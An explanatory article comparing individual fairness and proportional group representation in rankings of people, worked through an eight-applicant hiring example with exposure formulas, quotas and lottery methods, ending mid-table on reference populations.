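# Individual fairness and group fairness in rankings: equal treatment of similar scores against proportional representation

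## What a ranking distributes, and two demands on it

A ranking of people orders candidates, usually by a score meant to show how well each suits some purpose. Employers, universities and online marketplaces use rankings to decide whom to look at first. Few readers reach the bottom of a list, so its order also determines who gets looked at at all. Since the mid-2010s, some computer scientists have studied what the people on these lists are owed, both as individuals and as members of groups such as women or ethnic minorities.

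*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) uses an example with eight candidates, four men and four women. Suppose all eight have applied for the same job. The table lists them in score order, meaning by decreasing score with no adjustment for group. The last column estimates the attention each place brings.

| Place | Candidate | Gender | Score | Exposure of the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
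| 1 | u1 | man | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | u2 | man | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 3 | u3 | woman | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 4 | u4 | man | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 5 | u5 | man | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 6 | u6 | woman | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 7 | u7 | woman | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 8 | u8 | woman | 0.62 | 0.32 |

One complaint about the list is that women are half of the applicants but hold one of the first four places. If the employer had promised that women would fill at least half of the first k places, rounded down, for every k from 3 upwards, the employer would have broken that promise at k = 4, 5 and 6. u2 could also complain that he scored 0.04 less than u1, a difference of about 4 percent, but can expect 37 percent less attention. This second complaint is not about gender, since both are men.

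Applicants u5, a man, and u6, a woman, have nearly equal scores of 0.73 and 0.72. But one has to rank above the other, and an employer who reads only the first five applications will see his and not hers.

### Where the scores come from

The score is the number used to order the candidates. It is meant to measure relevance or merit, but it can do so poorly. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), a score of 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant. Elsewhere the score may be an exam mark, a customer rating, or a measure of how closely the wording of a CV matches a job advertisement.

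American hospitals rank the medical graduates they would like to train, and LinkedIn gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) treats these as two cases of the same problem. Universities also rank their applicants, and marketplaces such as Airbnb, Uber and TaskRabbit rank people who depend on the platform for income. Because of that dependence, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, treat a place in the list as an economic good.

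Software now does much of the ranking in recruitment. In 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked employers how they automate hiring. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers use tools early in the process, before anyone meets the candidate, including to score and rank people from CVs and written applications. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 posts.

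Some of these tools use language models, which can order applicants in two ways. The model can rate each application separately, and ordinary software then sorts the ratings, or it can read several applications together and return them in order. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tries both on profiles written for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. In the main experiment, a model rates profiles one at a time, and in a further one it ranks random groups of three for the same project. *ConFit v3* (2026) trains a model specifically to re-rank CVs for a job. On two real datasets, this model did better than prompted general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

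Such a score can stray far from merit. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms. It sent one of them, Talenteria, the same CV for the same legal post ten times, and the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Talenteria, which uses OpenAI's models, replied that it had since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring. Applicants can also change their scores by rewriting their CVs. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had language models rewrite real CVs to fit a posting and then ranked them by similarity to it. One round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20, although the applicants were the same. The arithmetic below takes the eight scores at face value, but u5 may not be the better candidate by 0.01,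 or at all.

### Position bias and exposure

Viewers give most of their attention to the top places, whatever is listed there, which is called position bias. The cleanest way to detect it is to shuffle a list and see whether the top place still gets the most clicks. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) did this with ten million recommendations of related articles, some of them in random order. The top place drew 53 percent more clicks than it would have without any bias in one system, and 87 percent more in another. These figures can't be applied directly to job applicants, because they come from article recommendations with tiny click rates (0.19 percent and 1.28 percent at the top).

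More recent evidence comes from closer to the labour market but has a weaker design. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that, on a platform for one-off shifts, the chance of a user marking a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between place 1 and place 16. The order within those lists was not randomised, so some of the fall may reflect better recommendations at the top, and the paper presents the result as descriptive.

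In hiring, how much attention a candidate gets can depend on their score even without a ranked list. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who prioritises the candidates a tool has marked green, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

Replacing the human reader with a language model does not remove the problem. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models lists of 15 CVs with one suitable candidate and varied that candidate's position. A small model without special training did much better for some positions than for others. A large commercial model varied less, and ordinary fine-tuning on lists did not remove the sensitivity. Only a method designed to counter it reduced it substantially. A candidate can therefore lose attention both because of the order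 in which a model reads the applications and because of the order in which a recruiter reads the model's output.

To reason about attention one needs a number for it. Exposure is the attention that a place in the ranking can be expected to bring, and the usual formula for place j is

exposure(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j).

This gives 1/log₂2 = 1 for first place, 1/log₂3 ≈ 0.63 for second, 1/log₂4 = 0.50 for third, and so on down the last column of the table. The curve is steep at the top and nearly flat at the bottom, so moving from second place to first adds 0.37, while moving from eighth to seventh adds 0.02. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, and base 2 makes the value of first place exactly 1.

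The formula is a convention taken from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of the quality of search results. It isn't based on observations of recruiters, and real attention may fall faster. Biega and colleagues mention that it may shrink geometrically. If it halved with every place, u8 would get less than a hundredth of what u1 gets instead of about a third. Singh and Joachims also allow for exposure to be zero after place k, which fits an employer who reads one screen of results. The choice matters a great deal for u5 and u6. On the standard curve, u6 gets 0.36, 8 percent less than u5's 0.39. If exposure ends after the fifth place, he still gets 0.39 and she gets nothing.

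Small differences in score can add up across a group. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job, three men with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men average 0.03 more. In score order they take the first three places, and by the formula their average exposure is 0.71 against 0.39 for the women. (The paper puts the women's shortfall at 30 percent. That is close to the absolute gap of 0.32; in relative terms they get about 45 percent less.)

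Sorting by score serves the person reading the list. A common measure of how useful a list is to its reader is the sum of each candidate's score multiplied by the exposure of their place. Whenever attention falls from each place to the next, score order gives the highest total, a result that search engine researchers call the Probability Ranking Principle. If a lower scorer stands directly above a higher scorer, exchanging the two raises the total by the difference in their scores times the difference in exposure, and such exchanges remain possible until the list is in score order. For the eight candidates the total is 3.30. Putting u6 above u5 would lower it by only 0.0003, which the reader would hardly notice, but would move 0.03 of exposure from him to her. The total does not account for how the candidates themselves fare.

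### How a ranking differs from a yes-or-no decision

Much of the early work on fairness in algorithms dealt with classification, which sorts people into a few classes, such as those who get a loan and those who do not. A bank that lends to everyone who scores above 0.70 would approve both u5 and u6. If u6 raised her score to 0.80, the bank's decisions about everyone else would stay the same.

In a ranking, moving one person up pushes others down. Suppose the employer moves u6 from sixth place to fourth. She gains 0.07 of exposure, u4 drops to fifth and loses 0.04, and u5 drops to sixth and loses 0.03. The gains and losses cancel because the eight places have a fixed total exposure, which reordering only redistributes.

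A ranking also has no natural line between success and failure. Yang and Stoyanovich observe in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016) that a place in the top five is at least as good as one in the top ten, which is at least as good as one in the top twenty, so an outcome is good or bad only by comparison. University admission is an intermediate case, because applicants are ranked, but if all that matters is getting in, the last person admitted does as well as the first.

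A ranking differs most sharply from a pass mark when two people have the same score. The pass mark gives them the same result, but the ranking has to put one above the other. If u6 had also scored 0.73, one of the two would still have had to go first, and the other would have lost 0.03 of exposure for no reason connected with the job. García-Soriano and Bonchi assume that every tie has been broken beforehand. Biega and colleagues point out that the display also separates people whose scores barely differ. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case in which everyone is equally relevant. No single fixed list can then distribute attention fairly, since somebody has to be last.

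A pass mark can also separate nearly equal scores. For example, a pass mark of 0.725 would admit u5 and reject u6. But it does this at only one point on the scale, whereas a ranking separates every pair of neighbours.

The order can also affect how well a recruiter judges people. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a human screener who tires while reading applications and makes different errors late in the pile than early on. Two similar candidates then get different assessments because of their positions in the pile, even though the screener isn't biased against either. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing recruiters at work.

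Checking scores alone is therefore not enough to test a system for bias. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, created 100 fictitious candidates for five jobs, then added signals of sex, age, disability and other characteristics to their CVs without changing their qualifications. The changes in score and shortlist membership stayed within tolerance for every variant, but the average change in rank produced a borderline warning.

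### The two demands

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the ways relevant to the task be treated similarly. Proportional representation, the form of group fairness discussed here, requires that a group's share of the top places or of exposure match its share of a reference population.

The treatment that matters in a ranking is mostly visibility. In *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) read both kinds of fairness as claims to visibility, one for similar individuals and the other for groups. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age, disability or religion. Computer scientists often use the term more loosely for any group whose treatment they want to examine. The reference population is the set of people whose make-up determines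 a group's due share. Here it is the eight applicants, so the women's due share is half. If the employer had instead chosen all qualified people in the region, the women's share might be higher or lower.

The complaint about the first four places is based on proportional representation, and u2's complaint is based on individual fairness. The two demands hardly conflict over u5 and u6. Under individual fairness, u5 and u6 should receive nearly the same attention, and neither has a strong claim to be ranked ahead of the other. If u6 takes fifth place, women hold two of the first five places.

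The fourth place is harder. To give women two of the first four places, the employer has to rank u6, who scored 0.72, or a lower-scoring woman above at least one man now in the top four. The closest of those men in score is u4, with 0.81. Whether two people 0.09 apart still count as similar depends on what "similar" means and on how much difference in attention a given difference in score can justify.

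## Equal treatment of similar scores

To treat similar applicants similarly, an employer needs to know how similar two people are and how much their treatment may differ. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) relates the two in one inequality. The paper is about classification, but Biega and colleagues and others later based definitions for rankings on the same idea.

### The similarity condition

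Take two people, x and y. Let d(x, y) be the distance between them in the respects that matter for the task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one. The employer's procedure M gives each person a set of chances over the possible outcomes, so Mx is the set of chances that x faces. D measures how far apart two such sets are. The condition is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

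The outcomes of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance D between the two people's outcomes can be the difference between their chances of a yes.

Suppose that d is the difference in score. u5 and u6 are 0.01 apart, so their chances of an interview may differ by at most one percentage point. A pass mark between their scores makes their chances differ by 100 points. A classifier without randomness can meet the condition only by treating everyone alike or by keeping every accepted applicant at the full distance of 1 from every rejected one. The second option is impossible when scores are closely spaced. García-Soriano and Bonchi conclude more broadly that such a classifier can't meet the condition at all. A lottery does better because it can change applicants' chances gradually with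 their scores.

If the employer has four interviews to give, the widest spread of chances that the condition allows is from 68 percent for u1 to 33 percent for u8, with 44 percent for u5 and 43 percent for u6. The weakest applicant's chance is this high because the scores only run from 0.62 to 0.97, so no two applicants are more than 0.35 apart. Dwork and colleagues point out that the distance between very dissimilar people should be close to 1. If the employer treated 0.35 as the full distance, the condition would no longer rule out guaranteeing u1 an interview and giving u8 no chance of one, and the chances of u5 and u6 could differ by three percentage points.

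D also has a second version, which uses the ratio of two chances instead of their difference. This matters when the outcome is rare. Chances of 2 percent and 1 percent are one percentage point apart, but the first person is twice as likely to succeed as the second.

The condition therefore has little content until somebody specifies d, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask people only which pairs are equally deserving, because few can put a number on similarity. The condition also allows more than one procedure, and giving everyone the same chances always satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the compliant procedure that best serves its own purposes, and they show that a linear program, a standard and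 fast kind of optimisation, can find it.

In a ranking, the outcome is a place in the list. A fixed list gives everyone a different place, so D is 1 for every pair. Tossing a coin for fifth place would give u5 and u6 identical chances, but u4 and u5, who are 0.08 apart, would still never trade places. The lottery therefore has to cover the whole list.

The condition also limits the gap in expected exposure to d times the difference in exposure between the best and worst places, which is 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 for eight places. With this choice of d, score order far exceeds the limit for u1 and u2, whose gap is 0.37 against a limit of 0.04 × 0.68, or about 0.03. It only slightly exceeds the limit for u4 and u6, who are 0.09 apart and have a gap of 0.07 against a limit of 0.06.

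### Ordering, closeness and proportionality

People who call a ranking individually fair may have any of three demands in mind:

- ordering: never place a lower score above a higher one;
- closeness: give close scores close exposure;
- proportionality: give exposure in proportion to score.

Ranking by score satisfies ordering by construction. It fails on closeness, as u2 complains, because his score is 4 percent lower than u1's but his exposure is 37 percent lower. To check proportionality, we can divide the total exposure of the eight places, 3.95, among the applicants in proportion to their scores.

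| Candidate | Score | Exposure in score order | Exposure in proportion to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| u2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| u3 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| u4 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| u5 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| u6 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| u7 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| u8 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

u2 has a good complaint against u1 but a poor one against the ranking as a whole, because he already gets more than his proportional share. The six applicants below him all get less than theirs, and u6 is furthest short, by 0.09.

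There are other ways to meet some of the three demands but not all of them. Drawing the whole order at random would give everyone the same expected exposure. That satisfies closeness, but u1 would get no more exposure than u8, and nearly every draw would put some lower score above a higher one. Proportionality also satisfies closeness in this example, since a 0.04 difference in score becomes a 0.025 difference in exposure. But it conflicts with ordering, because first place gets an exposure of 1.00 and u1 is due only 0.61, so u1 must sometimes give up first place to people who scored less.

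Proportionality also depends on where the scale starts, and hiring scores, unlike hourly wages, often have no natural zero. With the current scores, u1 is due about 1.6 times as much exposure as u8. If the employer subtracted 0.5 from every score, the order and the gaps would stay the same, but u1 would be due nearly four times as much exposure as u8.

All of these demands take the scores as given, but two people with similar qualifications may have quite different scores. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) reprints results from the German job portal Xing for the search "Brand Strategist" in January 2017. A man in fifth place had values of 139 for work experience and 25 for education, while a woman in 30th place had 123 and 56. The top ten nevertheless passed a statistical test for balance between men and women. Xing may have had good reasons for this order that the two values don't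 capture, but the example shows that a list can look balanced by gender while people with similar records are ranked far apart. *iFair* also notes that Biega and colleagues assume scores that are already fair to individuals.

### Equity of attention

Biega and colleagues turned proportionality into a definition and a method in 2018. They borrowed the principle from research on equity in psychology and economics, where it means that what people receive should be in proportion to what they contribute. A ranking offers equity of attention if, for any two people 1 and 2,

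a₁ / r₁ = a₂ / r₂,

where a is the attention a person receives and r is their relevance, for which the score stands in. In score order the ratio is 1.00 / 0.97 = 1.03 for u1 and 0.63 / 0.93 = 0.68 for u2.

Because of position bias, a single list can rarely give people attention in proportion to their relevance, so Biega and colleagues apply this condition to a series of rankings. They require A / R to be the same for everyone, where A is the attention a person has accumulated over the series and R is the relevance they have accumulated. Someone who gets too little attention in one ranking can be compensated with a higher position in a later one. For u1 and u2 to share the top two places in proportion to their scores, u1 should come first in about 55 of every 100 searches.

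The paper also describes a case for giving everyone equal attention whatever their scores. It applies when the scores are probably biased and nobody can correct them with confidence, or when the list doesn't answer a query, as with a page of election candidates.

To measure how far a series falls short, they add up the absolute gaps:

unfairness = Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|, summed over all persons i.

Attention and relevance are first rescaled so that each adds up to 1 in every ranking. For the eight applicants in score order, the absolute differences between the two add up to 0.22. If the employer shows the same list to 100 readers, this total grows to 22, because the same people lose out every time. Half of the total is the excess attention that u1 and u2 receive, and half is the attention that the other six lack, since the formula counts surpluses and shortages alike.

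Reshuffling can bring the total for these eight down to zero on average, because attention falls off faster than their scores do. But if u1 scored 0.97 and the other seven 0.05 each, reshuffling couldn't do this, because he would be due 73 percent of all attention and first place gets only 25 percent.

Reshuffling also puts less relevant people in front of the reader, so the method includes a floor on quality. Each time a new search arrives, a program looks for the order that minimises

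Σ |(Aᵢ + aᵢ) − (Rᵢ + rᵢ)|,

where A and R are the totals so far and a and r are what the new ranking would add. The quality of the new order has to be at least θ times that of score order. (Quality here is discounted cumulative gain, with each score r entering as 2ʳ − 1.) With θ = 1 the program may only rearrange people who are tied, and with θ = 0 it may choose any order. Exchanging u1 and u2 costs 0.6 percent of the list's quality, so a floor of 0.99 would permit it.

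Biega and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, Airbnb listings and answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They assumed how attention was distributed across the ranking instead of measuring it. In one set of runs, first place received all the attention. In another, attention halved with each place and stopped after the fifth.

In artificial datasets of 100 people each, the quality that had to be given up to improve fairness depended on how relevance was distributed. When everyone was equally relevant and only first place counted, the program rotated everyone through the top, and unfairness returned to zero after every 100 rankings with no loss of quality. When relevance fell in a straight line, no one was tied, and the program did better than ranking by score only with a quality floor below 0.8. When relevance fell exponentially, the program could not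 change anything with a floor of 0.5 or more.

The Airbnb experiments used guests' ratings as relevance, with 3,944 listings in Boston, 1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong. One test repeated a single ranking 20,000 times in each city. Another cycled through seven rankings based on different ratings, such as cleanliness and location, for 21,000 rankings in total. Unfairness stayed low without a quality floor but rose steadily when listings were ranked by score. Results were better still in the seven-ranking test, where even θ = 1 worked very well because many top listings had the same rating and the order varied from one rating to another. In the Boston runs where only first place counted, the rankings often lost less quality than the floor allowed.

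The paper concludes that equity often reduces quality only slightly because many people have equal scores. That may well be true for Airbnb, where ratings cluster near the maximum. The eight applicants have no tied scores and are closer to the straight-line case.

The other difficulty is that balancing attention across rankings takes time. If only the top place counts and the ratings are nearly equal, a Boston listing comes first about once in 4,000 searches, which doesn't help a host who needs a booking this month. On StackExchange, each person appeared in few rankings, and balancing the attention they received took longer. An employer filling one job may have only one reader and one list, so no later ranking can make up for unequal attention in the first.

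*Beyond Exposure* (2026) describes proportional exposure as the most commonly used fairness metric in online ranking algorithms, but objects that equal exposure need not bring equal income. For example, a driver whom an app shows first at four in the morning may earn less from that position than one shown first at rush hour. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes that the ratio of exposure to relevance is undefined for a person with zero relevance, and cites an alternative that avoids the division. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) counts eight measures of fairness to individual items, all based on exposure.

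### Averages and unwanted attention

Balagopalan and colleagues raised two further objections in 2025. One is that a total or an average can hide how attention was divided in each search. Suppose two equally relevant people take turns in first place, and first place gets all the attention. On average each gets the half they are due, but in any one search one of them gets all the attention and the other gets none.

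One of their alternative measures sorts the amounts of attention a person receives across searches from low to high, does the same with the person's relevance, and averages the gaps between the two sorted lists. For these two people it gives 0.5 instead of zero. Equity of attention relies on taking turns, but by this measure taking turns can remain unfair however long it continues. Whether that is a defect of taking turns or of the measure depends on what the attention is for. A freelancer with rent to pay has reason to prefer a few clients at a time to many at once with long gaps between, but someone who needs only one job offer may not care.

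They also replace the sum of everyone's gaps with the largest single gap, since one person can fare very badly even when the sum is small. The choice made a large difference on about 6,200 doctors' profiles from RateMDs, where their method cut the largest gap between average attention and average relevance by 70 percent, compared with 28 percent for the method of Biega and colleagues. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, both methods cut it by 69 percent. The older method still did better on the sum, which it minimises. However, the largest gap can belong to someone who gets too much attention, as it does for u1 when the eight applicants are in score order.

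The other objection is that some attention harms the person who receives it. Suppose there are four searches for dentists, two for good ones and two for rude or bad ones, and the first two places in each search get half the attention each. One dentist appears in the first two places only in the two favourable searches, and another only in the two unfavourable ones. Both receive a total of 1.0, so if they were equally relevant in all four searches, the rankings are fair by the usual measures.

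Balagopalan and colleagues multiply both attention and relevance by the polarity of the query, which is positive for a favourable search and negative for an unfavourable one. With values of +1 and −1, the first dentist now has +1 and the second −1, although both are due zero. In their tests, every fairness measure changed once they included polarity. Leaving it out often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially on measures of group fairness. They call this fairwashing. Polarity hardly matters for the eight applicants, since every reader of that list is looking for someone to hire, but it would matter if the same employer ranked its staff for redundancy.

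### Dense regions and local stability

Closeness is hardest to satisfy where many scores are close together. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) call such a part of a ranking a dense region, whose members are similar enough that a small change in the data could reasonably make them swap places. They illustrate it with ten invented computer science departments, scored by a weighted average of publications in artificial intelligence and computer systems.

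| Places | Scores | Distance to the next region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 39.2, 37.9, 36.7 | 11.3 |
| 4 to 7 | 25.4, 24.4, 23.8, 22.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 11.9, 11.0, 9.6 | |

The top department, "Lakefront University", has 36 publications in systems. With four fewer it would rank third, but it would need 17 fewer to rank fourth. Lakefront is therefore only slightly ahead of the next two departments but well ahead of the rest. A student with offers from the departments in places 4 to 7 might sensibly ignore their order and choose by location.

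Local stability measures this for each item. The user first chooses k, the number of places an item may move before the move counts as significant, and the range of reasonable changes to its data, such as up to five publications in artificial intelligence and three in systems. A change belongs to the stable zone if neither it nor any smaller change moves the item by more than k places. Local stability is the share of all reasonable changes in this zone. A value of 1 means that no reasonable change moves the item significantly, and a value near 0 means that almost any does. Exact calculation is intractable in general, so Campbell and Moskovitch estimate the share by sampling.

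The calculation is easy with a single score. Suppose a change of up to 0.05 either way is reasonable and any change of place counts, so that k = 0. u5 and u6 would swap after a change of 0.01, which gives each a stability of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. u7 and u8 have 0.4, and u1, u2 and u3 have 0.8. u4 has 1, because his nearest neighbours are 0.08 away. If a move of one place doesn't count, u5 and u6, which form a dense region of two, also reach 1. The figure of 0.05 is made up, and a real one would have to be based on how much error the scores contain.

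To find dense regions in longer lists, the paper raises k step by step and looks for the first large jump in stability. It tests this method on CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by publications. Carnegie Mellon in first place and the University of Illinois in second were completely stable. Georgia Tech and Stanford, in fifth and sixth, had scores of 11.58 and 11.56, and one publication fewer in systems would have put Georgia Tech eighth.

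An item can also be unstable because of the scoring formula. Campbell and Moskovitch trained a model to reproduce a sports website's ranking of the top 100 basketball players from their statistics. Joel Embiid was in the top ten, but very small changes to his statistics dropped him out of it, however many places of movement they allowed. They suspect that the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned a quirk of his record, which covered only 39 games that season. In such a case, two players with almost the same statistics can end up far apart in the ranking. Rotating players with close scores would not help, because the model has already given similar players different scores.

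Where the formula is sound, an employer could treat each dense region as a tie and rotate its members, while keeping the regions in order. Among the eight applicants, u5 and u6 might take turns, as might u7 and u8. Reversing both pairs would leave the ranking almost as useful to the reader. But u1 and u2 would keep their gap of 0.37 unless the employer also counted them as tied. In a pool of thousands, where each applicant is close to the next, any boundary between regions separates two people who are nearly equal. The condition of Dwork and colleagues avoids such boundaries because the permitted difference in treatment grows gradually with the distance between two people.

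## Proportional representation of groups

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) still describes proportional representation among the top places as a common approach. But a group's share can be measured in places or in exposure, and the share it is due can depend on its size or on its scores. These choices lead to different lists for the eight applicants.

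### Quotas in every prefix

A prefix of a ranking is its first k places, for any k. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, let the user set a minimum L and a maximum U for each group g in each prefix:

L(k, g) ≤ number of members of g in the first k places ≤ U(k, g).

A program then searches for the most useful list within these bounds. The user has to supply the bounds, and the method gives no guidance on choosing them. The problem is manageable when each person belongs to only one group, but when people can belong to three or more, even checking whether any list meets the bounds can be intractable.

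The employer's promise to the women is a prefix quota. Suppose it now covers both genders, so that each must fill at least half of the first k places, rounded down, from k = 3. u1, u2 and u3 keep the first three places. The first four must include two women, so fourth place goes to u6, the best woman left. Fifth place is open to anyone and goes to u4. Sixth place must go to a woman again, which brings in u7, and u5 and u8 take the last two places. The result is

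u1, u2, u3, u6, u4, u7, u5, u8,

which García-Soriano and Bonchi give as a valid ranking as close as possible to score order.

u6 now stands three places above u5, who scored 0.01 more than she did, and she has 0.10 more exposure than he has. The reader loses very little, since the sum of score times exposure falls by only 0.2 percent. u4 and u5 are the only applicants who end up lower than before.

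### Allowing for chance

A shortage of women near the top may be a coincidence, especially in a short list. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, therefore reject a list only if the shortage is too large to put down to chance. They imagine filling each place by a coin toss that picks a member of the protected group with probability p, the target share. If the first k places contain n members of the group, the prefix passes when

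F(n; k, p) > α,

where F is the probability of getting n or fewer members in k tosses, and α is a threshold such as 0.1. The list has to pass at every k.

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the test requires at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The ranking of the eight applicants by score passes. It has only one woman in the first four places, but if a fair coin toss decided whether each place went to a woman, the first four would have one or none 31 percent of the time. The same ranking fails the employer's quota, although the quota and the test both use a target of half.

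Testing every prefix also gives a list many chances to fail. With these thresholds, a list filled by fair coin tosses fails 9 percent of the time if it has eight places and 13 percent if it has nine. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each test more lenient. For a list of 1,000 places, they lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.0096, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 10 percent.

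The tolerance matters most for small groups. For example, the US government aims for people with disabilities to make up 12 percent of workers in federal agencies. A quota of 12 percent, rounded down, requires one disabled applicant in the first nine places. The test, even without the correction, requires none until place 19, so a recruiter who reads the first ten applications might see no disabled applicants on a list that passes.

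When a list fails, the method rebuilds it from the top. At each position, it takes the best remaining protected candidate if the minimum requires one, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from either group. Candidates within each group stay in order of score.

### Quotas in every block

An employer can also divide the list into blocks of k places, such as pages of results, and set a quota for each block, so that the count starts again with every block. A list of four women followed by four men would meet a prefix quota that only sets a minimum for women, because the early surplus counts towards the later places, but it would not meet a quota of two women in each block of four.

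For the eight applicants, this block quota gives u1, u2, u3, u6, u4, u5, u7, u8. u5 regains sixth place, which u7 held under the prefix quota. Each block places two men above two women, which the quota allows because it ignores the order within a block. Smaller blocks limit this separation. With one woman in every two places, the list becomes u1, u3, u2, u6, u4, u7, u5, u8.

### Shares of exposure

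A test that counts group members in a prefix or block gives every place in it the same weight. Zehlike and colleagues reprint the top ten results for several searches on Xing in January 2017. The lists for "economist" and "copywriter" each had one woman. By the standard exposure formula, the economist, in first place, had 22 percent of her list's exposure, and the copywriter, in seventh, had 7 percent of hers. Both lists fail the test at a target of 40 percent, which requires two women in the first nine places.

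Singh and Joachims put the constraint on exposure itself. They average the expected exposure of each group's members and require

average exposure of men = average exposure of women.

A single list can rarely give the groups exactly equal exposure, so the method uses a lottery over lists. A linear program first finds each person's chance of getting each place, choosing the most useful set of chances that meets the equal-exposure constraint. A standard theorem shows that these chances can be converted into a lottery over complete lists, with at most 50 lists for eight people. The groups get equal exposure on average, but one group may get more in any single draw.

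For the eight applicants, the most useful lottery of this kind needs only two lists:

- u3, u1, u2, u4, u6, u5, u7, u8, with a chance of 84 percent;
- u1, u3, u2, u4, u6, u5, u7, u8, with a chance of 16 percent.

Nearly all of the women's gain goes to u3, who now usually comes first. u6 moves up one place, and u7 and u8 stay where they were. First place gets so much exposure that putting a woman there most of the time nearly closes the gap between the groups. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that a constraint on groups can leave large differences between members of the same group.

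This lottery also breaks the employer's quota every time, because both lists have only one woman in the first four places. The quota leaves women with well under half the exposure.

| Rule | Women in the first four places | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Score order | 1 | 38.1% |
| Two women in each block of four | 2 | 40.0% |
| Prefix quota from k = 3 | 2 | 40.5% |
| One woman in each block of two | 2 | 43.8% |
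| Lottery for equal average exposure | 1 | 50.0% |

If a man is ranked first, women receive at most 49.3 percent of the exposure, even if they hold all of places 2 to 5. An employer who promises women "half the visibility" therefore has to say whether that means half of the places or half of the exposure.

A simpler way to build such lists is to add a fixed bonus to women's scores and sort as usual. A bonus of 0.08 produces the two lists above, with u1 and u3 tied for first place. But Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that no fixed formula for scoring individuals gives the best balance of usefulness and group fairness in every case, even if it takes account of group and adds random noise. Suppose all the men have one score and all the women another. Any fixed formula without noise then puts all the men above all the women or the reverse, while a fair list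 would mix them in a way that depends on the number of each. In their experiments, re-ranking the finished list while considering several partial lists at once came much closer to the best balance. Their fairness measure is also stricter than that of Singh and Joachims because it counts the gap between the groups in every draw, so an advantage in one draw can't cancel a disadvantage in another.

### Headcount or merit

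Equal average exposure gives each group exposure in proportion to its size, whatever its members scored. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with their six applicants for the software job, with every score now 0.01 higher. Equalising exposure between the groups makes the list only 0.4 percent less useful. But if the women had scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint would produce the same lottery, and roughly every second applicant on the list would be unsuitable.

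Their alternative makes exposure proportional to merit:

average exposure of men / average score of men = average exposure of women / average score of women.

This is the same as dividing the total exposure between the groups in proportion to their total scores. It applies the idea behind equity of attention to groups instead of individuals. The four men's scores total 3.44 and the four women's total 2.87, so the women are due 45.5 percent of the exposure instead of 50. The same two lists can achieve this split, but u3 now comes first in 36 percent of draws instead of 84.

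Proportional representation could mean dividing exposure among groups by headcount or by merit. A group with a lower average score is due a smaller share by merit, but its share by headcount is unaffected. The merit version therefore depends on how far the scores can be trusted and, like equity of attention, on where the scale starts. It can also be impossible to satisfy. The three women who scored 0.03 or less would be due about 2 percent of the exposure, but even the bottom three of six places receive 36 percent of it.

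Singh and Joachims call the headcount version a demographic parity constraint and the merit version a disparate treatment constraint. The second name is unfortunate because disparate treatment in discrimination law means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and this constraint itself uses group membership to set people's chances. They also propose a version that makes a group's expected clicks (exposure multiplied by relevance) proportional to its average relevance.

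### Which population counts

A headcount share also needs a reference population. Suppose an employer hires in a town where half of the working-age residents are women. Women make up 60 of the 200 applicants for a post, and 20 of the 50 applicants who meet the stated requirements.

| Reference population | Women's share | Minimum in the first 10 places | Minimum in the first 25 places |
|---|---|---|---|
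| Residents | 50% | 5 | 12 |
| Applicants | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Qualified applicants | 40% | 4 | 10 |

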